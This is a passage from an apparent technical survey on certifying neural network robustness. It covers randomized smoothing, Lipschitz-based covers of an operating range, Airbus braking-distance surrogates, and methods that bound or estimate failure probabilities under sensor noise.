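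Fixing the required radius in advance also saves samples, because sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) does this in stages of increasing size. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound would raise the error rate. On CIFAR-10, decisions using confidence sequences took an average of about 530 to 2,170 samples, or 0.05 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the radius, compared with about 2,000 to 4,600 samples for the staged method.

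Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They replace the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear around x, then sample from the resulting distribution. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling but not the error from the linear approximation, although they present the result as a formal guarantee. The noise used in smoothing is large enough to push inputs far outside the region where a network is nearly linear, so a safety argument would also need a proven bound on the approximation error.

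### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius, which must again be √d times an ℓ∞ limit to cover it. For CIFAR-10, covering a change of 8/255 in every value requires a radius of 1.74, which few images reach. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 7.3% of images at 1.75. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the required radius is 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, certifying that radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

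Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ change of size r for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least order r·√d in 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that, among noise drawn independently for each pixel, Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d. Both results concern certificates that use only the vote, so they do not rule out better ones that use information about the network.

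Higher resolution may increase the certified radius in ℓ2, but not in ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels might allow four times the σ and so four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the certified change per pixel, which is the ℓ∞ radius, stays the same. However, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, find that the upper limit on even the ℓ2 radius falls in proportion to 1/√d. They slow this decline by splitting each image into two smaller ones and smoothing them separately.

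With few inputs, the ℓ2 radius needed after the conversion stays small. If the vehicle's network returned a class, covering the errors of its three scaled sensors would take an ℓ2 radius of √3 ≈ 1.73. With a lower bound of 0.99 on p_A, certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of σ ≈ 0.74, about three quarters of each sensor's error limit.

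## From tested points to the whole operating range

The certificates described so far, including those based on noise, each cover a ball around one input. An operating range contains infinitely many inputs, but finitely many balls can cover it if each input variable has a lower and an upper limit. Tests at the centres of those balls can then prove a property for every input in the range.

### The covering argument

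Let f be a safety score, with failure when f(x) ≤ 0, and let L be a sound bound on its Lipschitz constant over the range. If every input x in the range lies within a distance r of some tested point p, then

f(x) ≥ f(p) − L·‖x − p‖ ≥ f(p) − L·r.

If every tested score exceeds L·r, where L is a Lipschitz constant and r is the covering radius, no input in the range can fail. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that finitely many random samples cannot completely rule out a violation by themselves, but can when combined with L and r.

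An engineer can apply the argument as follows:

1. Divide the range into box-shaped cells and run the network at the centre of each. For each cell, r is the distance from the centre to a corner.
2. If a score is zero or less, the centre is a counterexample.
3. If the score exceeds L·r, the whole cell is safe.
4. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. Split the cell and test the pieces, or compute a local Lipschitz bound for the cell, which may be smaller than L.
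5. If a cell is still inconclusive at the smallest size worth testing, remove it from the operating range. The system must then use a fallback whenever a measurement falls in that cell or within sensor error of it.

The toy network's score is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, and its exact constant L is √2. Suppose x₁ ranges from 2 to 4 and x₂ from −1 to 1. If the whole range is one cell, r is √2, so L·r is 2. The centre (3, 0) also scores 2, so the test is inconclusive because the score must exceed L·r. Splitting the range into four equal squares halves L·r to 1. Their centres score 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, all above 1, which proves that no input in the range fails.

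The procedure always finishes if the lowest score in the range is a positive number m, because any r below m/L is small enough. No finite grid is enough if the score reaches zero anywhere, as *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) points out. That paper's method also rounds every comparison in the unfavourable direction, because a rounding error could otherwise make a check that narrowly fails appear to pass. LipVor, the algorithm in *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024), sets a small threshold ε so that after finitely many tests it either proves that the score is positive everywhere or finds an input that scores below ε.

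For a classifier, the score is the margin. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) derives the grid spacing from the margin and the Lipschitz constants of the classes. But the margin is zero on the boundary between two classes, so no cover can prove that it stays positive across a range that contains both classes. The engineer has to choose a property that can hold everywhere in the range, for instance that "brake" outscores every other class whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 m.

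A cover can also prove accuracy if the true value y(x) changes at no more than a known rate L_y. To show that the error stays below a limit E, the engineer uses E − |f(x) − y(x)| as the score. The score's Lipschitz constant is at most L + L_y.

### What a complete cover costs

Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If L is 10 in the ℓ2 norm and the smallest tested score is 0.5, r must be below 0.05. A test at the centre of a cube with side s is s·√5/2 from the corners, so s must be below 0.0447. That takes 23 points per axis, or 23⁵ ≈ 6.4 million tests. With ten inputs, the same calculation gives 32 points per axis, or about 10¹⁵ tests. At 10,000 runs per second, the five-input cover takes 11 minutes and the ten-input cover takes about 3,600 years.

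A loose bound on L increases the number of tests required. If the bound is three times the true constant, the cells must be a third as wide, which multiplies the number of tests by 3⁵ = 243 for five inputs and by 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

A better arrangement of the points can reduce their number by at most a factor of about ten. Suppose the score is 0.5 everywhere except in one cone-shaped dip of radius 0.05, where it falls to zero at slope 10. Tests that leave a gap of that size can miss the dip. In five dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 fills about 1.6 millionths of the unit cube, so covering the cube takes at least 608,000 balls, about a tenth of the number of points in the grid. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction upside down, with one bump hidden in one of many cells, to prove a lower limit on the number of evaluations a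 search needs.

*Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026) gives the general rule that, with d inputs, ruling out a hidden change of size ε takes on the order of (L·diameter/ε)^d tests. Only additional structure, such as a score that depends on few of the inputs, avoids this exponential growth in d.

### Fewer tests where the score is high

The grid uses small cells everywhere, even where a high score would allow larger ones. With L = 10, for example, a score of 5 at a tested point covers a ball of radius 0.5 around it. Adaptive splitting starts with large cells and divides only the inconclusive ones. Suppose the score of the five-input network is 0.5 + 10·x₁, where x₁ is the scaled distance to an obstacle. At a given x₁, the cells can be about 1 + 20·x₁ times as wide as at x₁ = 0. Over the whole range, this reduces the number of tests from 6.4 million to about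 80,000. If the score is close to 0.5 everywhere, splitting does not reduce the number of tests.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, split cells until the function changed little across each one. For a test function with two inputs, a uniform grid had 22,500 points, while adaptive covers had 14,898 or 3,315, depending on the tolerance. These tolerances were looser than the grid's, so the figures may overstate the reduction. In the worst case, the number of cells grows as fast as in a grid.

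Halving one side of a cell at a time creates far fewer new cells than halving all five at once. Sharifi and Fazlyab list several rules in use for choosing cuts, such as splitting the cell with the worst bound, and cutting it along its longest side or the side that improves the bound most.

### Lipschitz global optimisation

An algorithm can also use the results of earlier tests to choose where to test next. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, do this in a program called DeepGO, which searches for the lowest and highest values of a network's output. For one input and a Lipschitz constant K, the search for the lowest value works as follows:

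1. Run the network at both ends of the interval.
2. From each tested point, draw a line that falls at slope K on either side. The true curve cannot pass below these lines, which together form a sawtooth.
3. Run the network at the position of the lowest tooth. Between neighbouring points y and y′ with scores w and w′, the tooth is at ½(y + y′) + (w − w′)/(2K), and its height is ½(w + w′) − ½·K·(y′ − y).
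4. Repeat until the lowest tested score is within a tolerance ε of the lowest tooth. The true minimum lies between the two.

Suppose K = 6 and the scores at 0 and 1 are 3 and 2. The tooth between them is at about 0.58, with a height of −0.5, so failure is still possible. If the network scores 1.5 there, the two new teeth both have a height of 0.5, so three runs are enough to prove that the score is positive on the whole interval.

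For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches, so each value it tries for the first input requires a complete search over the second, and so on. If every search takes 10 runs, two inputs take 100 runs and eight take 100 million. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the number of neurons affects how long each run takes.

Ruan and colleagues first tested six networks with two inputs each. They ran DeepGO on a notebook computer and compared its running times with published times for two other tools, measured on a more powerful workstation.

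| Network | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 100 neurons | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 layer, 1,000 neurons | 1.8 s | 7 min 58 s | Timeout |
| 6 layers, 250 neurons | 15.1 s | 9 min 48 s | Timeout |

They then trained seven networks of 5 to 19 layers on handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. In each of 20 images, they let four groups of eight pixels, one group at a time, take any values between black and white. For one image of a 0, they report that a network's confidence in the right answer never fell below 74.36%. On an image of a 9, the same kind of change could lower one network's confidence to 1.8%, while another's stayed above 94.2%.

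The digit results are not proofs because they rely on an estimate of K. Ruan and colleagues say in the notes to their code that they fixed K in advance for the two-input networks but, for the digits, estimated it during the search. The estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points, multiplied by a number greater than 1. They argue that it eventually exceeds the true constant as the tests fill the interval, but a real search stops long before then. If the first tests all return the same score, the estimate is 0 and the sawtooth is flat, so the search stops even if there is a deep dip between the tested points. A sound version needs a proved bound on K, which would usually be larger than the estimate and make the search slower.

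### Images with few parameters

Eight pixels are a small part of any image, and covering all the pixels would take far too many cells. A cover is possible only if a few parameters, such as the camera's position, describe how the images vary.

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) introduces Tiler, an algorithm that divides the range of the parameters that produce the images into cells. For each cell, it finds a box containing every image the cell can produce and bounds the network's output over that box. It then compares these bounds with the range of true values in the cell. For example, a network might estimate a car's distance from the centre of its lane. If the true distance in one cell lies between 1.0 and 1.1 m and the network's output lies between 0.9 and 1.3 m, the error there is at most 0.3 m. The largest such bound over all the cells bounds the error on every image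 that the parameters can produce.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also searches over geometric parameters. It approximates each pixel's value with straight line segments, uses Lipschitz optimisation to find how far the value can go beyond them, and shifts the segments by that amount. A verifier can then check the network for pixel values between the shifted segments.

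When no formula describes the camera, researchers have used a learned image generator in its place. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for two systems. One keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway, with position and heading divided into 128 × 128 cells, and the other brakes a car, with distance and speed divided into 100 × 100 cells. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so it holds for the real camera only if the generator can also produce the camera's images.

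Verification can take a lot of computation even with only two parameters. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that verifying a braking system took 125 GPU-hours with a simple method and 374 with a more precise one. Adding a third parameter divided into 100 cells would raise the lower figure to about 12,500 GPU-hours.

### Surrogates for braking distance

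Airbus has studied surrogates for a model that takes few inputs and calculates the distance an aircraft needs to stop on a runway. This reference model is too large and slow for the aircraft's computers, so a small neural network would replace it on board. An overestimate may cause an unnecessary warning, but an underestimate could let an aircraft run off the end of the runway, so the surrogate must never underestimate the reference distance.

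Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, relax the requirement that a network never underestimate to one that holds with high probability. They train a network, find its largest underestimate on a separate calibration set, and shift all its predictions up by that amount. The calibration set then contains no underestimates, but a standard statistical bound on the remaining risk would be invalid because the same data determined the shift. They solve this with a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once. They also add an estimate of the shift to the training loss, so that the trained network needs a smaller shift.

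*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) gives results for 544,000 training points and 181,000 calibration points. Before the shift, networks trained with two other losses underestimated the braking distance in 53% and 55% of tests. After the shift, the proven limit on the probability of an underestimate was one in 2,500, with a one-in-a-billion risk that an unlucky calibration set made this limit wrong. The best mean squared error without a shift was 5.3. After the shift, it was 94 with the new loss and 112 and 142 with the other two.

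This guarantee is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs. If the distribution is uniform over the operating range, the surrogate could underestimate every distance in a region that makes up 0.04% of the range, and the guarantee would still be true. Ducoffe adds that the choice of range matters, because certification authorities require the chosen range to be larger than the real one and because one surrogate may be used for several real ranges.

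Gauffriau and colleagues replace the probabilistic guarantee with one that covers the whole operating range, which they divide into cells. They use the fact that the reference function never falls when an input rises, as braking distance never falls when speed rises, rather than a Lipschitz constant. They give the network the same property by allowing only non-negative weights and increasing activations. In each cell, the network's output at the lowest corner must be at least the reference value at the highest corner. Suppose the reference distance is 1,200 m at 60 m/s and 1,280 m at 62 m/s. If the network returns at least 1,280 m at 60 m/s, it also returns at least 1,280 m at 61 m/s, where the reference distance cannot exceed 1,280 m.

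They tested the method on an aircraft calculation with six inputs.

| Network | Typical error (RMS) | Overestimates in tests | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotonic, grid cover | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotonic, adaptive cover | 445.7 | – | Yes |

The guarantee adds little error compared with raising the training values by 300, but the error is almost 100 times that of the ordinary network. The coarse grid explains much of this difference, since 150,000 points in six dimensions allow only about seven values per input. Gauffriau and colleagues still found the results acceptable for the application.

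Later Airbus work no longer requires the network itself to be monotonic. Ducoffe describes a method that computes bounds on the network's output in each cell and compares them with the reference values at the corners. If the bounds are too loose, the method divides the cell further for the network only, so it needs no more runs of the slow reference model. The talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, given at Airbus, uses these surrogates to teach several ways of computing such bounds.

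### Inputs that nobody tested

Most published certificates concern a test set, and a certificate at one image proves nothing about the next image the camera takes. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, object that local robustness gives no guarantee for inputs where nobody has proved it. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that researchers use test sets anyway because the inputs that matter usually have no formal description. In the five-input example, even 10,000 certified balls of radius 0.05 fill at most 1.6% of the operating range.

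A system can avoid this gap by using a global bound on L to certify each input when it arrives. It accepts the answer only if the certified radius exceeds the largest sensor error. The reading from an exact sensor would then lie inside the certified ball, so it would have led to the same answer. The engineer does not have to describe the operating range, but nobody knows in advance how often the system will reject an input. At radius 36/255, even the largest LipNeXt network would either abstain or answer wrongly on 58.8% of ImageNet photographs. A vehicle can't rely on run-time certification alone unless it can stop safely whenever the network abstains.

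Covering the range shows before deployment where the system will work, but this is feasible only for networks with few inputs. Ducoffe reports a check of 304,000 boxes over three inputs of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system. A fast method proved between 70% and 84% of the boxes robust in 7 to 15 minutes, depending on the network. An exact method took from 4 hours 20 minutes to 198 hours. Covering the range works well together with certification at run time, which the system can use in the boxes that were not proved robust beforehand.

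Leino and colleagues use run-time certification to guarantee a global property. They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if any two inputs at most ε apart receive the same class, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A classifier meets this definition if it abstains wherever the certified radius is below ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart had certified radii of at least ε/2 for different classes, their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and would need to have both classes, which is impossible.

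For networks without a small Lipschitz constant, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses low confidence as the reason to abstain. Under the stricter of its two properties, an input with confidence above a threshold τ cannot have a neighbour in another class. Under the new, looser property, two neighbours cannot be in different classes if both have confidence above τ, which is enough if a person reviews all the less confident answers.

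Their tool, TwoSafe, follows pairs of neighbouring inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them at each layer. One test network recognises human activities from 561 sensor measurements and has 500 ReLUs. TwoSafe checked all inputs between −1 and 1, with changes of up to 0.01 in each. It proved the stricter property for τ = 99% in 2.5 seconds. For τ = 90% it could prove only the looser property, and for τ = 60% it found a counterexample even to the looser one. TwoSafe uses the weights to bound the output over large regions at once, whereas covering the range of 561 inputs with test points would be infeasible. The ACAS Xu network has only five inputs but is deeper, and checking it took much longer. With changes of up to 0.001, the stricter property took 3 minutes for τ = 99% and almost 2 hours for τ = 70%, even though Athavale and colleagues confined three of the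 inputs to narrow intervals.

Because the property concerns pairs of inputs, splitting the range can leave some pairs unchecked. If the program cuts the range at 0.5 and checks each half separately, it never compares 0.4999 with 0.5001. TwoSafe therefore makes neighbouring pieces overlap. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also develops a splitting method for global robustness.

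If a complete proof would take too much computation, sampling can support a weaker claim about new inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* gives lower bounds on the network's robustness at those inputs that hold with high probability. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of inputs.

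## Bounding how often failure occurs

Normally distributed sensor noise will occasionally push the input outside any certified ball, so an engineer cannot rule out failure. The engineer can still prove an upper bound on how often failure occurs, and a small Lipschitz constant helps lower that bound.

We return to the toy network at (2, −1) and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2 to each input. The score is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, so failure requires x₁ to fall from 2 to 1 or below, a drop of five standard deviations. The true failure probability is about Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For a real network, nobody knows this probability, so the engineer needs an upper bound on it.

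### Noise that leaves the certified ball

No input within the certified radius r fails, so the probability of failure is at most the probability that the noise is longer than r. With two inputs, the probability of such noise is exp(−r²/(2σ²)). The local constant gave a radius of 1, so the bound is exp(−12.5) = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. This is 13 times the true failure probability because the bound includes all noise longer than r, even noise that raises the score.

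With d inputs, the noise typically has length about σ√d. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so σ = 0.2 gives a length of about 11. A ball of radius 1 then contains practically none of the noisy images, and the argument proves only that the failure probability is at most 1. A useful bound from that radius would require σ below 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018.

### Smooth scores stay near their typical value

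A better argument for many inputs starts from the median m of the score under noise. Half of the noisy inputs score at least m. Since the score changes at a rate of at most L, an input that scores m − t must be at least t/L away from every input in that half.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much noise can be that far away. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it in the 1970s, as did Christer Borell independently. Take any set that contains half of the noisy inputs and widen it by a distance r in every direction. The inequality states that the probability left outside is at most Φ(−r/σ), the value for a set with a flat boundary. Hence

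P(f ≤ m − t) ≤ Φ(−t/(L·σ)).

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. A better-known version uses the mean instead of the median and has a looser right-hand side, exp(−t²/(2·L²·σ²)). Mathematicians call results of this kind concentration bounds.

In the toy network, L is √2, and the mean and median are both almost exactly 1. Failure means a drop of t = 1.

| Argument | Limit on the failure probability |
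|---|---|
| Concentration about the mean | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Concentration about the median | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Certified ball | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True value | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The certified ball gives the best bound here partly because it uses the local constant of 1. Noise can move an input anywhere, so the concentration bounds need a constant that holds everywhere. With the global constant, the certified radius is only 0.707, and the ball's bound is exp(−6.25) = 1.9 × 10⁻³, the same as concentration about the mean.

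An engineer can also use a local constant in a concentration bound. Wherever x₂ ≤ 0, the toy network's score is ReLU(x₁) − 1, whose slope is at most 1. Applying that formula to all inputs extends the score beyond this region with the same constant, and such an extension exists for any score and any region. Failure then requires that x₂ rises above 0 or that the extended score falls to 0. Each has a probability of at most Φ(−5), so the probability of failure is at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, twice the true value.

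The advantage of concentration grows with the number of inputs. The table assumes L = 1, σ = 0.2, a score of 1 without noise and a median score of 1 with noise.

| Inputs | Certified ball | Concentration about the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 20% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3,072 | 100% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

But the median score under noise can be much lower than the score without noise. Suppose the score is 1 at x and falls with slope 1 in every direction. With 20 inputs, its median under noise is only about 0.12, and the network fails 20% of the time, matching the bound from the ball argument. The engineer therefore has to measure the median instead of using the score at x.

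The engineer can find a lower bound on the median score by running the network on 1,000 noisy copies of the input and sorting the scores. The 450th lowest score is below the true median with more than 99.9% confidence. If that score is 0.9 and L·σ is 0.2, the failure probability is at most Φ(−4.5) = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Without a Lipschitz constant, the engineer would need about 2 million test runs without a failure to show the same thing.

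### Why random tests find deep failures

Smoothness also makes serious failures easier to find. Suppose the network fails at some input with a score of −s or lower. The score can rise by at most L per unit of distance, so every input within a distance of s/L also fails. When s is large, random tests are likely to hit this ball of failing inputs.

If two inputs are spread uniformly over a unit square, with L = √2 and s = 0.2, the ball has a radius of 0.141 and covers 6.3% of the square. The chance that n tests all miss it is 0.937ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 71. So 71 tests without a failure rule out any given ball of this size inside the square with 99% confidence. With five inputs, the ball fills only 0.03% of the unit cube, and the number of tests needed rises to about 15,500.

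Random tests are less likely to hit a failure in a corner, because most of the ball around it lies outside the input range. Excluding such a failure takes 291 random tests with two inputs and about 495,000 with five. For such small problems, a regular grid, as in the covering argument, is usually better. A 5 × 5 grid excludes every failure of this depth in the square with certainty, and a grid of 32,768 points does the same for five inputs. Random tests are more useful when the engineer can record inputs from real use but cannot describe their range.

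The confidence level is valid only if the network is fixed before anyone draws the tests. If an engineer retrains the network after a test reveals a fault, the new network needs new tests, because training may have fitted it to the old ones.

Ruling out shallow failures this way takes many more tests. A failure of depth 0.02 fills a ball one tenth as wide, so finding it takes about 100 times as many tests with two inputs and 100,000 times as many with five. The engineer can avoid this increase by requiring every test to score above a positive threshold s. If any input scores 0 or less, every input within s/L of it scores at most s. So if all 71 tests score above 0.2, they exclude any given failure away from the edges, however shallow. This works only where the network's scores are well above 0.

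### Smoothness for most pairs of inputs

The arguments so far need a Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, and a few steep regions can make that constant very large. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this demand is too strong where nobody is attacking the system. They require smoothness only for most of the inputs that occur. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the distribution of real inputs. The network has probabilistic Lipschitzness if

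P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

When ε = 0 and r is unbounded, this becomes the ordinary Lipschitz condition with constant k, except on a set of input pairs with probability zero.

The definition compares two separate inputs, whereas sensor noise produces two versions of one input. Two independent photographs from a vehicle's camera are hardly ever within sensor error of each other, so for images the condition covers only a tiny share of all pairs, and those pairs may be unusual. The condition is easier to interpret for a network with a few measured inputs.

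The 2019 paper proposes an algorithm that places two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from the outputs to find regions containing every pair of inputs that breaks the condition. It then uses importance sampling, drawing more samples from these regions and giving each of those samples less weight to correct for this. The algorithm proves that pairs outside the regions are safe, but it only estimates the probability of a violation. The paper reports no experiments.

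In 2020, Mangal and colleagues replaced the sampling with a calculation. They describe the real inputs with a generator, a second network that turns normally distributed random numbers into images. Their program, PROLIP, takes a box of those random numbers, computes a second box that contains all the resulting images, and bounds the classifier's Lipschitz constant over the second box. It also computes the exact probability that two random draws both land in the first box.

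They ran PROLIP with generators that take 100 random numbers. The table gives the bounds on the Lipschitz constant for boxes of three sizes around five random centres.

| Box extends from its centre by | Handwritten digits | Small CIFAR-10 classifier | Large CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11 to 18 | 180,000 to 330,000 | 5 to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 115 | 420,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 115 | 420,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |

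The bounds stop growing at 0.001 because the computed box of images already covers the classifier's whole input space. But even a box that extends by 0.1 contains at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the probability, since each of the 100 numbers has at most an 8% chance of falling within its range. For the digits, the experiment therefore establishes a constant of 115 for all images without using probability, and a smaller constant for only a negligible share of them.

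Combining boxes is also difficult. Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that adds up the probability that both inputs fall in the same box. If the boxes are separate, this total can't exceed the probability of the most probable box, so it can reach 90% only if a single box holds at least 90% of the probability. Ten boxes with a probability of 10% each, for example, contribute only 10 × 0.1² = 10%. They leave open how to choose the boxes.

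### Computing a proved limit on the probability

Verifiers that bound the output directly can also bound the probability of failure. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from CROWN's bounds, which give a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the score for inputs x inside a box. If the linear function is positive, so is the score. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability that a·x + b ≤ 0, which is much easier to compute because a·x is a weighted sum of the inputs.

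Suppose the errors are independent and symmetric, and none exceeds ε. If the linear function has the value μ > 0 at the original input, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(failure) ≤ exp( −μ² / (2·ε²·‖a‖₂²) ).

For example, suppose each of 100 inputs can lower the linear bound by 0.01, and μ is 0.5. In the worst case, all the errors lower the bound together, for a total of 1, so a worst-case proof fails. But independent errors mostly cancel, and the formula gives a failure probability of at most exp(−12.5) = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

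PROVEN needs almost no more computation than CROWN. The table gives the largest error per pixel that each method could certify, averaged over ten images.

| Network | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN, 99.99% | PROVEN, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 0.0525 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0129 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

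Accepting a failure probability of 0.01% helps a lot on the small network but little on the deepest one. Raising it to 50% hardly helps further, which suggests that the main obstacle is loose straight-line bounds.

These results are proofs when the errors are bounded, but PROVEN's treatment of normal noise is not a proof, because the linear bounds hold only inside the box and normal noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues choose σ so that the box extends three standard deviations, but with independent noise, all 784 pixels of a digit stay inside such a box only about 12% of the time. A sound version has to add the probability of leaving the box to the failure probability, and it needs a box of about 5.3 standard deviations to keep the added probability below 0.01%.

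Splitting the problem into cases tightens the limit, as in ordinary verification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input range into boxes and uses CROWN to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. For normal noise, the probability that an input falls in a given box is easy to compute. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The method repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability, using sampled inputs to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

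On one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, this method proved in 47 seconds that the probability of violating a property was at most 1.5%. On another, it proved in about four minutes that the probability was between 0.8% and 7.6%. The lower limit is also useful because it proves that the network violates the property fairly often under the assumed noise. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder, with gaps of 8 to 65 percentage points between the lower and upper limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

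*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on unsettled ReLUs instead. For each case, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the case occurs and the score is positive, then adds up each bound over all cases. In the toy network, one split is nearly enough to determine the failure probability. If the second ReLU is off, failure means x₁ ≤ 1, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If it is on, failure requires two five-standard-deviation errors at once, which adds less than 10⁻¹².

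Wang and Tsiotras asked whether networks kept the required margin at least 95% of the time under small, normally distributed noise. They compared their program, BaB-prob, with PROVEN and with PV, the verifier from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which splits the input range. The table shows the share of problems each method decided within 120 seconds, using the better of BaB-prob's two versions.

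| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Collins Aerospace bearing networks | 400–800 | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

As with ordinary verification, splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound and that it always reaches an answer for ReLU networks. In their experiments, however, they estimated the probability of each case by sampling, so the published answers hold with a stated confidence, above 99.99% for nearly all problems. A 95% threshold allows one failure in 20, far too many for most safety functions.

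### Searching for rare failures

Sampling works for any network, but plain sampling rarely meets a rare failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break the search into easier stages with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the assumed distribution and run the network on each.
2. Set a threshold that the 10% of inputs closest to failure reach.
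3. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back across the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine rounds.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled all 500 of the network's properties, of which 172 could fail. Multi-level splitting found a failure for all 172, while plain sampling missed eight of them, even with 10 billion samples per property. A typical run of multi-level splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The method also ran on an image classifier with 2 million parameters in 5 to 15 minutes.

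A failing input found this way proves that failure is possible, but a search that finds none gives only an estimate, without a guaranteed confidence level. The surviving samples can all gather around a broad dip in the score that never reaches zero and miss a narrow, deeper dip elsewhere. A sound Lipschitz constant reduces this risk by limiting how narrow a dip can be. If L is 1, a dip from 0.5 to −0.5 must extend at least 1 from its lowest point in every direction.

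Other methods extrapolate from common outcomes to rare ones. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applies one such method, RoMA, to language models. RoMA runs a classifier on thousands of randomly changed versions of one input and records its confidence in the runner-up class each time. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the runner-up would win. On small networks, RoMA's results were within 1% of an exact count. On ACAS Xu, it finished in under 16 minutes, while the exact count had not finished after 24 hours.

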